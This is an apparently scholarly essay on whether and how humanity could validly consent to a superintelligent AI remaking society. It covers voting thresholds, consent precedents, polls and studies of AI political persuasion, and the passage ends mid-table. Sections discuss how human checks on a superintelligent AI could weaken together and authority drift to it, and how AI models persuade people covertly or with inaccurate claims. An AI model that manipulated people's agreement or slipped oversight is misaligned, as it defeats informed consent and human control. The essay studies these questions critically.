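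If the sceptics are right, part of the case against an imposed utopia is mistaken, because an AI can't take away a kind of authorship that elections never gave people. But the sceptics can still object to unequal power. Estlund considers a right against being subject to others who are not equally subject to you, even if they know better what the law should be. Rule by an AI would seem to violate such a right if an AI is something people can be subject to.

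Lovett and Zuehl argue that something else is missing. They imagine that a reliable deity provides an algorithm that takes in the state of society and produces perfectly just laws. If a country replaced its parliament with this algorithm, nobody would have power over anybody else, because everyone would be equally powerless. They grant that a society as unjust as ours would have strong reasons to make the change, but they think people would lose their share in authoring their laws.

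Their example is persuasive to anyone who already feels that loss, but Kolodny could deny that there is any. He thinks a rigid old constitution that constrains people is a problem only because of its bad effects, and this algorithm has none. The example doesn't settle the argument, but the sceptics have to accept that if equality is all that matters, people would lose nothing of democratic value by voting to replace every parliament with a perfect machine.

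### From the vote to what the AI does

If Lovett and Zuehl are right, the woman who voted yes is a joint author of the decision to ask the AI. By Hobbes's rule she would then have to answer for whatever it did within the authority it was given, but that doesn't show that her judgement shaped what the AI did.

Lovett and Zuehl discuss a small society whose elders make all the important decisions but would lose their position if people stopped supporting them. They think the people author the fact that the elders rule, but don't author the elders' decisions unless they also determine what those decisions are. By the same reasoning, people who voted for an open request would author the fact that an AI rules them, and not much else. They would author more of the result if they voted for a detailed request.

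Even then, a problem could arise in how the request is carried out. Lovett and Zuehl suggest that if an outsider keeps arranging the world to fulfill people's joint intentions, those people may not count as expressing their intentions. That can't rule out every helper, since governments have always relied on builders and civil servants. Presumably it matters whether people's decisions continue to guide the work, so that the helper would have to stop if they changed their minds.

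This kind of control is normal when people delegate small tasks to AI. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that when an AI agent acts inside someone's online accounts, the user's permission should be explicit, limited to particular tasks and revocable, and the user should be able to see a log of what the agent did. Without an effective way to revoke permission, the arrangement starts to look like handing over the account.

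People can stay in charge without approving every action. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual acts, and proposes a "delegation envelope" for AI agents. The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and outside it must refrain or refer the matter to someone else. It is often uncertain whether an act falls inside, so the agent may have to reach a set level of confidence that it does, which can rise with the stakes. It might need to be 90 per cent sure before moving a meeting and 99.9 per cent sure before selling a house.

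This scheme would be hard to apply to building a society, because nearly every important act would have high stakes. The AI would either ask constantly or rely on its own judgement that humanity had already agreed. If the AI estimates those probabilities itself, it is interpreting its own mandate. A superintelligent AI might interpret it very well, but people would find it harder to tell whether it had.

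Revel and Pénigaud doubt that the authority of such an AI could stay conditional. They argue that legitimacy depends on people giving authority conditionally, within a community of relative equals. With a superintelligent agent, they write, this authorization "would become unconditional", because nobody would be qualified to resist its judgement, and deference to a legitimate authority would become blind.

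As stated, this goes too far, because we can say no to people without being their equals. A homeowner can dismiss her architect without being able to design a house, and patients refuse treatment from doctors who know far more than they do. But the homeowner can also hire another architect, ask a friend for an opinion and notice when the roof leaks. If she could do none of these, she would still have the right to dismiss him but little idea when to use it.

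Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligent AI with authority over a limited area, such as checking whether countries keep their treaties. This authority is formally very conditional, because human institutions can override or dissolve the AI's role and must reauthorize it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job.

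Rost thinks the conditions could still become a formality. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because they can see what happens to inflation, question its officials and replace them. These checks normally work independently, so a secretive bank may still have to answer to parliament. With a superintelligent AI, he argues, the checks would weaken together, since they all depend on people's ability to judge its performance for themselves. The AI might even understand better than anyone else whether the measures of its success were good.

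He compares this with the Roman dictators, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for up to six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus took the office, dealt with a military crisis and resigned after sixteen days. But his advantage over other Romans was limited, and he lived among people who expected him to give the power back and could punish him if he didn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that people who review an AI system's actions need enough information, competence and time, and must actually be able to refuse or stop an action.

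People could also vote away their conditions. Rost describes legislatures that see an AI performing well in one area and sensibly give it another, then another. Each step is democratic, but people could end up governing very little for themselves without anyone having chosen that. This is also a problem for theories of joint authorship, because voters might share an intention behind every step without ever intending the result.

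Rost thinks some of these problems may be solvable. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of an AI's mandate, and several AIs could check one another. A sufficiently capable AI might also choose to accept correction because it saw the value of keeping people's trust. He thinks two problems need new theory, not just better design: how an AI could justify its decisions to people who cannot follow its reasoning, and what it would mean to contest the decisions of something so much more capable. A critic might reply that Rost was bound to reach this result because he took his tests from theories of democracy. He answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely pass the test of accountability. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but someone who cares only about good outcomes could still reject them.

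*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) takes the older view that the people subject to a power must authorize it and keep their original authority to set conditions on it. It adds that public authorization alone is not enough. If Rost is right, the people also need to understand enough to know when the AI has broken their conditions.

Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results. They could judge its work on malaria fairly well, because they can count the deaths, but a constitution much less well, because they disagree about what a good result would be. A vote could therefore keep an AI's authority conditional more easily over hospitals and vaccines, where few people mind who the author is, than over the terms on which people live together, where authorship seems to matter most.

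## Whose agreement would count as humanity's?

Nobody has ever put a question to the whole world and counted the answers. If an AI offered to build a utopia today, no person or institution would have the standing to reply for humanity. An AI that acted on approval from a body without that standing would be like the seller who sold the farmer's brother a racehorse without checking what the brother had permission to buy.

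The United Nations comes closest to a body that could agree on humanity's behalf. But each of the 193 members of its General Assembly has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts for as much as India, with over 1.4 billion. Important resolutions need a two-thirds majority, which the 129 smallest members could supply while representing only about 8 per cent of the world's population. On most matters, the Assembly can't bind its members. The Security Council can, but any of its five permanent members can block it. The delegates also speak for governments, many of which did not win free elections. Even an elected government has no mandate to settle how everyone will live, because its voters chose it to run one country for a few years.

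AI companies can reach more people than any government. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who helps design citizens' assemblies, points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users. She thinks no single government has the standing to consult the world about AI. But people don't ask a company to represent them by using its chatbot.

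### Who gets a vote?

Someone would therefore have to create an electorate before any vote could be held. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that the people "cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people".

A popular answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Robert Goodin's "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) shows that this includes many more people than it seems to. Suppose a town votes on whether to dam a river. Farmers downstream lose their water if the town builds the dam, but nothing changes for them if it doesn't. If only people the decision actually affects can vote, we have to know the result before we can list the voters, but the result depends on who votes. Goodin therefore thinks the principle should cover everyone who might be affected by any outcome of any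 question that could come up, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

Being affected by a decision can't always be enough to earn someone a vote on it. Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect them all, but they don't get a vote, because the decision is hers. Goodin's conclusion also looks too generous if one country wants a utopia only for itself. A superintelligence working for Denmark could greatly affect Brazil, so Brazilians could reasonably demand a guarantee that it won't, but that wouldn't entitle them to a say in how Denmark runs its hospitals. For a worldwide utopia, however, Goodin's conclusion seems about right, since the AI would be changing the terms on which everyone lives.

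"Everyone" includes about 2.4 billion people under eighteen, who would live with the result longest. The demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents should cast votes for their children, and the political scientist David Runciman has proposed letting children vote from the age of six. Parents already consent to their children's operations and choose their schools. But they can't choose whom their children marry, and choosing a society that may be permanent seems more like choosing a spouse than a school. Waiting for today's children to grow up wouldn't solve the problem, because more children would have been born by then.

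People who live under repressive governments are harder to include. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. Their rulers' agreement would not count as theirs, and an official count of their votes might not show what they want. In 2014 North Korean state media reported that every voter in Kim Jong Un's district had turned out and voted for him. Leaving these people out would deny them a say again, though some of them may have the most to gain from a better society. An AI could perhaps contact them privately, but people who have learned to give safe answers might keep giving them.

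Nobody can ask future people whether they agree, and which of them will exist depends partly on what the living decide. Someone can still represent their interests. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to make plans as if they were living in 2060, and those residents proposed bolder changes than residents who planned as themselves. But such representation can't amount to consent, because future people have not authorized anyone to act for them. Whether the living may bind them anyway is a separate question.

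### How many have to agree?

Requiring unanimity would help the man who voted no, because the AI couldn't go ahead without his agreement, but it would also give everyone else a veto. If 8.3 billion people decided independently, there would be an even chance of unanimity only if each person's chance of refusing was at most one in 12 billion, and people tick the wrong box by mistake far more often than that.

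Poland's old parliament worked in roughly this way. From the mid-seventeenth century, any single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to use this veto, and in the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one session passed any laws. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, shortly before its neighbours finished dividing up the country.

Anything less than unanimity leaves a large number of people who said no.

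| Share of humanity in favour | People against, out of 8.3 billion | Roughly the population of |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 billion | India and China |
| 90 per cent | 830 million | The United States, Indonesia and Brazil |
| 99 per cent | 83 million | Germany |
| 99.9 per cent | 8.3 million | New York City |
| 99.99 per cent | 830,000 | San Francisco |

A worldwide percentage also doesn't show where the dissenters live. Iceland has about 400,000 people, so a proposal could win 99.99 per cent of humanity even if every Icelander opposed it. They would be in the position of Stilz's Libyans, whom the French could always outvote. Switzerland protects its smaller cantons by requiring a constitutional amendment to win both a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. A stricter worldwide version could require a majority in every country, which would protect the Icelanders but also give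 a veto to any dictator who controlled their country's vote count.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose a threshold in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They ask what rule a person would want before knowing which votes they will win. Raising the required majority reduces the harm this person can expect from being outvoted, and unanimity eliminates it. But a larger majority also takes more time and effort to reach, and these rise very steeply near unanimity because the last few people can demand a lot in return for their votes. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement, and it need not be a simple majority.

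Buchanan and Tullock drew curves without numbers, but a simple example shows how the calculation works. Let x be the share of people a rule allows the rest to overrule, so x is 0.1 if a proposal needs 90 per cent support. Suppose the expected harm from being overruled is Cx, where C is how bad being overruled would be, and the burden of bargaining is d/x, so halving x doubles it. The total, Cx + d/x, is smallest when x = √(d/C). If C is 4 times d, x is 0.5 and a simple majority is best. If C is 100 times d, the best threshold is 90 per cent, and if C is 10,000 times d, it is 99 per cent.

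An irreversible decision raises C. People who lose an ordinary vote may have to put up with the result for five years before they can reverse it. If they had to put up with it for five hundred, C would be a hundred times larger, and the best rule would let the majority overrule only a tenth as many people, so a decision that would otherwise need 60 per cent would need 96 per cent. The majority also has a reason to be careful, because it might discover that it was wrong and be unable to reverse the decision.

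But delay can also do irreversible harm. About 60 million people die each year, and if the AI could save many of them, each year of bargaining would mean a great many avoidable deaths. If this made d a hundred times larger as well, the best threshold would return to 60 per cent. The political philosopher Brian Barry made a related objection to unanimity with the example of strangers in a railway carriage that has no sign about smoking. If smoking is allowed unless everyone agrees to stop it, one smoker can make all the others cough. One person could similarly keep the rest of humanity waiting ten years for a court hearing.

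Buchanan and Tullock also hoped that people would agree unanimously on the threshold itself, because nobody knows which future votes they will lose. That makes sense for a rule people will use hundreds of times, but much less for a single vote on a plan they have already read. They will favor whichever threshold helps their side, so a man who hates the plan will ask for unanimity and a supporter whose son is dying will ask for a simple majority.

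### Could the dissenters stay out?

The threshold would matter less if people who refused could go on living as before, and for much of a utopia they could. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions without stopping others from getting them, and someone who didn't want a longer life could decline the treatment. An AI could offer such things to each person separately, without humanity's agreement. It would need collective consent only for what people can't refuse individually, such as changes to who owns the land, what counts as a crime and who commands the police.

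For those, dissenters would need a territory of their own. If 99.99 per cent of people agreed, a town of 30,000 would contain about three dissenters. They would have to leave their homes and live among strangers from all over the world. Some of those strangers would have refused because they thought the plan was godless, and others because they thought it had too many rules.

The AI might not be able to leave dissenters from a worldwide utopia entirely alone. It would presumably stop them from building a dangerous AI of their own, and it might have to keep others off their land. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal, have driven off visitors for generations, and India forbids anyone to approach them. They live as they choose, but they now depend on Indian patrols and on the Indian government continuing to think they should be left alone. Dissenters would depend on the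 AI in much the same way. This would be far better than forcing them to join, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who objected to living at an AI's mercy.

### Earlier attempts to ask

The consent of indigenous peoples is probably the most developed example of collective consent. In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on their rights by 144 votes to 4. It calls on governments to consult indigenous peoples through their own institutions to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent" before approving projects that affect their land. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. Governments still disagree about whether a people can refuse a project. The United States said in 2010 it understood the phrase to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, but not necessarily their agreement.

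The results have been uneven. When a company wanted to mine bauxite in hills sacred to the Dongria Kondh people in eastern India, the Supreme Court told village assemblies to consider the matter. All twelve that met in 2013 rejected the mine, and it did not go ahead. Campaigners complained that the state government had chosen only twelve villages when more than a hundred had a stake in the decision. In Ecuador, the government let an oil company onto the land of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku without consulting them, and the company left explosives in the forest. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in Sarayaku's favour in 2012, about a decade later.

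The Dongria Kondh already had village assemblies, and a court could enforce their decisions against the company. Humanity has no equivalent of either. Still, two groups of scientists have tried to make their work depend on something like worldwide consent.

In December 2015, an international summit in Washington discussed editing the genes of embryos in ways that children would inherit. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to do this in patients until it was safe and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. They didn't say which society they meant, or how anyone would know it had reached a consensus. In 2017, a report by the US national academies set out conditions for allowing trials that did not include consensus. The following year, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. He had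 signed forms from the parents, but nothing close to a societal consensus. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Climate engineering raises the problem more sharply, because nobody could opt out of dimmer sunlight. In 2009 a group of British academics drew up the Oxford Principles, which say that researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and ideally obtain their prior informed consent. Harvard researchers later planned a balloon flight in northern Sweden to test equipment for releasing reflective particles, though the first flight would release none. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected in 2021. The project's advisory committee recommended a pause, and Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. In 2022 the founder of a small American company released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking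 anyone, and Mexico responded by announcing a ban.

In both fields, the demand for consent restrained the people who took it seriously but did little to stop anyone else. It worked only as a way to refuse, and neither group of scientists got as far as finding out how the world might give its consent.

### Asking about superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement similar to the gene editors', calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (full text in the Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, with five Nobel laureates and the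 two most cited scientists of all time among the early ones. Rost later counted over 133,000, or about one person in 62,000 worldwide. He also cites researchers who argue that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be impermissible.

"Buy-in" is vaguer than consent. It could mean a vote or a run of good opinion polls, but viewing something favourably isn't the same as permitting it. The statement sets no threshold for buy-in and doesn't specify which public must give it. Leaving these out may be sensible in a two-line statement meant to attract people as different as religious leaders and computer scientists, but someone would have to decide both before the ban could end.

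Landemore has a more definite plan, though it concerns what AI should be for and who should govern it, not whether to accept a utopia. She would begin with the AI companies, because they could reach hundreds of millions of people within a week. The companies would use their models to ask people what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and to draft a statement that most people could accept, which might take a few months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would meet, ideally alongside referendums, and send their conclusions to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. The result would have moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it.

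Parts of this have been tried on a small scale. Landemore mentions that Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022, and that Anthropic used an AI to interview nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries in a single week, but all the people Anthropic interviewed had chosen to use Claude. About 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, and none of the three big chatbots is officially available in China. Landemore accepts that a draft based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an investigation by The Economist that found AI models often have more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with, and tend to flatten the world's moral differences.

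She replies that every constitution people now accept as legitimate began with exclusions at least as serious. Men wrote most early democratic constitutions without any women taking part, and later generations kept the constitutions and corrected the exclusion. This defence works well for a document that people can amend but poorly for an irreversible decision, because the people left out would have no later chance to correct it.

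A global assembly chosen at random would avoid some of these problems. If it had 1,000 members drawn from everyone alive, about 175 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States, and nearly 300 would be children unless the organisers set a minimum age. Each person's chance of a seat would be one in 8.3 million. A smaller version met in 2021, when organisers used a lottery to choose 100 people from 49 countries to discuss climate change. They presented the assembly's declaration at that year's UN climate conference, where it had little visible effect.

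Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want an assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They argue that companies and countries would all prefer to slow down together, but that each fears the others will race ahead. To trust one another, these rivals need evidence from a witness they all believe that the others are keeping to the agreed pace. Evaluators hired by the companies can't easily reassure a rival government. An assembly might be a good witness without the authority to accept a utopia, because a witness only needs people to trust what it reports.

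The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such assemblies the last word because their members may change their minds after weeks of discussion, while everyone else would have to take the conclusion on trust. Ireland's experience supports her caution. A citizens' assembly recommended liberalising abortion law, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. A later assembly also recommended constitutional changes, but the government altered the wording, and in 2024 voters rejected the two resulting amendments by 68 and 74 per cent. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies are especially good at working out what a society values and how much risk it will accept. An assembly could do that for a utopia and leave the final decision to a vote.

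All of these consultations could take place after companies had already built superintelligence. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, complains that AI companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. His main example is an exercise in which Anthropic and a non-profit asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for Claude. Anthropic could decide whether and how to use their answers. Lovely sees the same pattern in Amodei's September essay, which says that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". In a television interview that month, Amodei suggested that democratic governments might oversee AI jointly. He said this would take years, but he has also written that very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

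Lovely is right that a public that has only discussed how superintelligence should behave hasn't asked for it. If that public later votes on what the AI should build, it will be voting in a situation it never agreed to. It is less clear who should have voted on superintelligence in the first place. Nobody held a referendum on whether to build the internet, and Lovely answers that AI is far more transformative, at least if Amodei is right about it. But that is also a reason to think that one country's vote wouldn't be enough. If Americans had approved superintelligence in a referendum, the other 96 per cent of humanity could still have said that they never agreed to it.

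### What people tell pollsters

Lovely thinks no public would vote for a technology designed to replace its labour, and recent American polls mostly support him. In the one closest to the question of utopia, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) published the results on 28 November in *Building an unpopular world*. In Teslo's summary, 59 per cent reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68 per cent want humans to make all major decisions.

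*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which described superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Besides opposing its construction, 61 per cent of voters thought humans would keep little or no control over it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports another poll, in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That poll, also covered in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), was by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

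| Pollster | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | Just over 2,000 US adults, published November 2026 | A world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Blue Rose Research | Same | A world without work | 65% against, 20% for, 15% unsure |
| Blue Rose Research | Same | Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered US voters, late September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose it |
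| AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | What AI companies should do, from four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The wording of a poll question can greatly change the result. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included an option to slow AI development down, only 30 per cent chose to stop it. Blue Rose offered a button that stopped AI, and 58 per cent said they would push it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal finding that 63 per cent favoured a pause to put safeguards in place. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. People with fairly steady views may still give different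 majorities to different questions, and the same could happen in a worldwide vote.

Blue Rose's results also need some caution. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticised an earlier AI survey by the firm for highlighting the 69 per cent who thought superintelligence would be mostly harmful, while burying a finding that Americans were almost evenly split between optimism and pessimism about AI. ITIF is a think tank that receives money from technology companies, but readers can check for themselves what the firm emphasised. The Bryson Gillette result makes it less likely that the opposition to superintelligence comes only from one firm's methods.

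None of the people polled was judging a specific plan, so the polls don't show that they would refuse every offer. Someone who dislikes the idea of a world without work might accept a society where work was optional, and someone who rejects rule by AI in general might reconsider if it came with a cure for her daughter. But the polls do suggest that an AI that went ahead now, assuming people would be pleased, would be acting against the stated wishes of most Americans.

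Americans are also only about 4 per cent of humanity. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. A worldwide vote on superintelligence might have quite a different result from an American one, although people can like AI products without wanting AI to run the world.

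## What would make humanity's agreement genuine?

Even if 90 per cent of people said yes to an AI's utopia in a worldwide vote, under rules that almost everyone accepted, they might not have consented to it. A patient's signature doesn't permit an operation if she was delirious when she signed, if her son had threatened her, or if the surgeon had told her it was only a blood test. People usually count as consenting only if they understand what they are agreeing to, nobody has pressured or manipulated them, and they have agreed to something definite. If the arrangement lasts a long time, they should also be able to change their minds.

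The simplest way to fail these conditions is not to read the plan. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network whose terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98 per cent missed that clause. The plan for a whole society would be much longer, but an AI could explain it to each person in their own language and answer questions for as long as they liked. If the AI explained it honestly, voters might be better informed than in any past referendum.

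### Choosing a life you can't imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a kind of ignorance that explanations can't remove. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say it's wonderful but that you can't know what it's like until you try. Paul thinks you can't make this choice in the usual rational way, by comparing how good each life would be for you, because you don't know what a vampire's life is like. Becoming one would also change what you care about. If drinking blood disgusts you now but would delight you afterwards, it isn't clear whether you should choose based on your current preferences or your future ones. Paul thinks that having a first child is a real choice of this kind.

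Moving into a utopia might be another. A woman who has always had to earn a living, and expects to die at about eighty, can't easily imagine three hundred years without a job. She might come to care less about achievement, her religion, or her family, and be perfectly content.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that we can treat this as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the new life would be worth 10 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth −5. Its expected value is 5.5, which she can compare with the value of the life she has. She can base the percentages on what happened to similar people who made the same choice. Paul objects that this means replacing your own view of your future with statistics about strangers. That objection seems weaker when the decision is about a whole society, because we want governments to use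 statistics about strangers. But nobody would have statistics about the first utopia. An AI could build a trial town, but this would be limited evidence about a whole society, because the volunteers would be the people most likely to enjoy it and would be free to go home.

A choice can be a valid act of consent without meeting Paul's standard of rationality. A woman can validly consent to her first Caesarean without knowing what one feels like. She needs to know what the surgeon will do, what the main risks are, and that she can't know everything about it beforehand. People could understand a utopia in the same way. Paul's argument does imply that the AI would also have to tell them how they themselves were likely to change. A devout man who agreed to a longer life would have a serious complaint if the AI had known, but not told him, that the new society would probably end his faith within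 ten years.

Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover who they would become. This is a sensible question for someone choosing only for themselves. But if 60 per cent of humanity chose a utopia out of curiosity, they would also be changing the lives of the other 40 per cent.

### A direction or a plan?

An open request doesn't specify what people are agreeing to. Medical researchers have argued for decades about a milder version of this problem. Biobanks store people's blood and health records for studies that nobody has thought of yet, so donors can't agree to each study in advance. UK Biobank recruited half a million people between 2006 and 2010 and asked them to agree to health-related research in general. Critics of such broad consent, including the philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason, argue that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general.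 Defenders such as the bioethicist Mark Sheehan reply that people are entitled to choose to leave later decisions to someone else.

Broad wording can also cover things people never had in mind. From 1990, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University. Many hoped to find out why diabetes was so common in the tribe. The consent form mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders", and researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors from Asia. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The university paid $700,000 in 2010 to settle the dispute and returned the blood. People who ask an AI to make things good will also have something in mind, perhaps a cure for cancer and an end to poverty. An AI that relied only on their words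 could claim their consent for much more.

In 2015 Christine Grady and colleagues reported that a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health had reached a compromise, in which broad consent is acceptable if someone oversees and approves the later studies and researchers keep in touch with donors where they can. Agreement to a general direction might similarly be enough for a utopia, if people set limits at the start and someone other than the AI checked each large step. But broad consent to a biobank is easy to defend partly because donors risk little, as a study they dislike doesn't change where they live or who governs them.

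Donors can also withdraw. UK Biobank will stop using their samples and records if they ask, although it can't remove them from finished studies. Leaving a utopia could be much harder, even if the AI never refused to let anyone go. If machines had grown all the food for forty years, hardly anyone would know how to farm, and the old hospitals would have closed. People do validly consent to irreversible things, such as donating a kidney, but that operation is over in a few hours, whereas a society keeps acting on people every day. Consent to something that continues, like sex or a medical trial, normally lasts only as long as the person keeps giving it.

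### Expecting it to happen anyway

People sometimes go along with something because they see no way to stop it. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks much of the AI industry has accepted handover for this reason. He lectured on the subject at Harvard in October 2026 and adapted the lecture the next month into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), stating that the views were his own. He says the industry expects AI to surpass people and gradually take charge of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said this "is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", and not because they agree that it is good.

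Ball rejects the consensus and thinks its believers have been poor forecasters. He argues that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He admits that he could be wrong, and that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if companies run by AI began to outcompete human ones.

It is hard to tell how widespread this resignation is. Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic, the company that critics most often associate with handover, and Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Jan Leike has denied that any such consensus exists. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with higher support inside the companies. That would be well short of a consensus, but Ball's claim is about what people expect, and many who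 expect handover may not support it. Mowshowitz also quotes Teslo as saying that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. Their continued work on AI therefore doesn't amount to consent.

David Hume discussed this kind of resignation in 1748, when he rejected other philosophers' argument that people consent to their government by remaining in the country. He said we might as well claim that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on the ship, though someone carried him aboard asleep and he would have to jump into the sea to leave.

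But a terrible alternative doesn't always make consent invalid. A man with appendicitis may die if he refuses surgery, yet he can validly agree to it, because his answer decides whether the surgeon operates and the surgeon didn't make him ill. If an AI is going to rule no matter what people say, their answer decides nothing, and saying yes is more like making a forecast than giving permission. The resigned lab employee Teslo met was making a forecast, and he may even have been helping to make it come true. If a thousand engineers each keep working because they are sure the other 999 will, they may all be right, even if none of them wants the result.

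Suppose instead that people could refuse, but that a less careful company would then build something worse. Agreeing would be more like consenting to surgery for appendicitis, except that the danger comes from people. A man who sets fire to a house can't say that those inside freely chose to jump into his van. Companies that warn of a dangerous superintelligence while offering to build a safe one are in a slightly similar position, though each can blame the others for creating the danger. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for promoting the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it.

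The AI making the offer might have had nothing to do with the danger. English law deals with a comparable situation, in which a man pressures his wife into guaranteeing his business debts to a bank. Although the bank hasn't pressured anyone, since a 2001 House of Lords ruling it has had to make sure that a solicitor explains the risks to her without her husband present, and it may lose the guarantee if it doesn't. An AI that knew people were agreeing out of fear should likewise not take their agreement at face value, even if it had done nothing to frighten them.

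### An adviser with an interest in the answer

A surgeon may gain from an operation he recommends, but the patient can ask another surgeon. An AI that proposed a utopia, however, might also be the best available adviser on whether to accept it, and it could talk to every voter at once. Researchers have run large-scale tests of how persuasive existing AI models are.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model argued for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

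Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best, while tailoring its arguments to the individual never added more than a point. This is partly reassuring, since an honest adviser would also use facts and evidence. But in the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 per cent of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The false claims may not be why these set-ups were more persuasive, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. A month later, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained.

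But consent is an act, and these participants had only changed their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. Conversations with an AI produced many more signatures, mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. The strategies that changed the most minds weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Of the eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. So an AI could get many people to say yes without their understanding the question any better.

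Participants in both experiments were paid to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to find out what would happen in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for a month before the test began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot slipped in arguments against some people's views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

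| Experiment | What the AI did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Argued for a position in one conversation | 9.4 points out of 100 |
| Same | Did so with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions | 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed |
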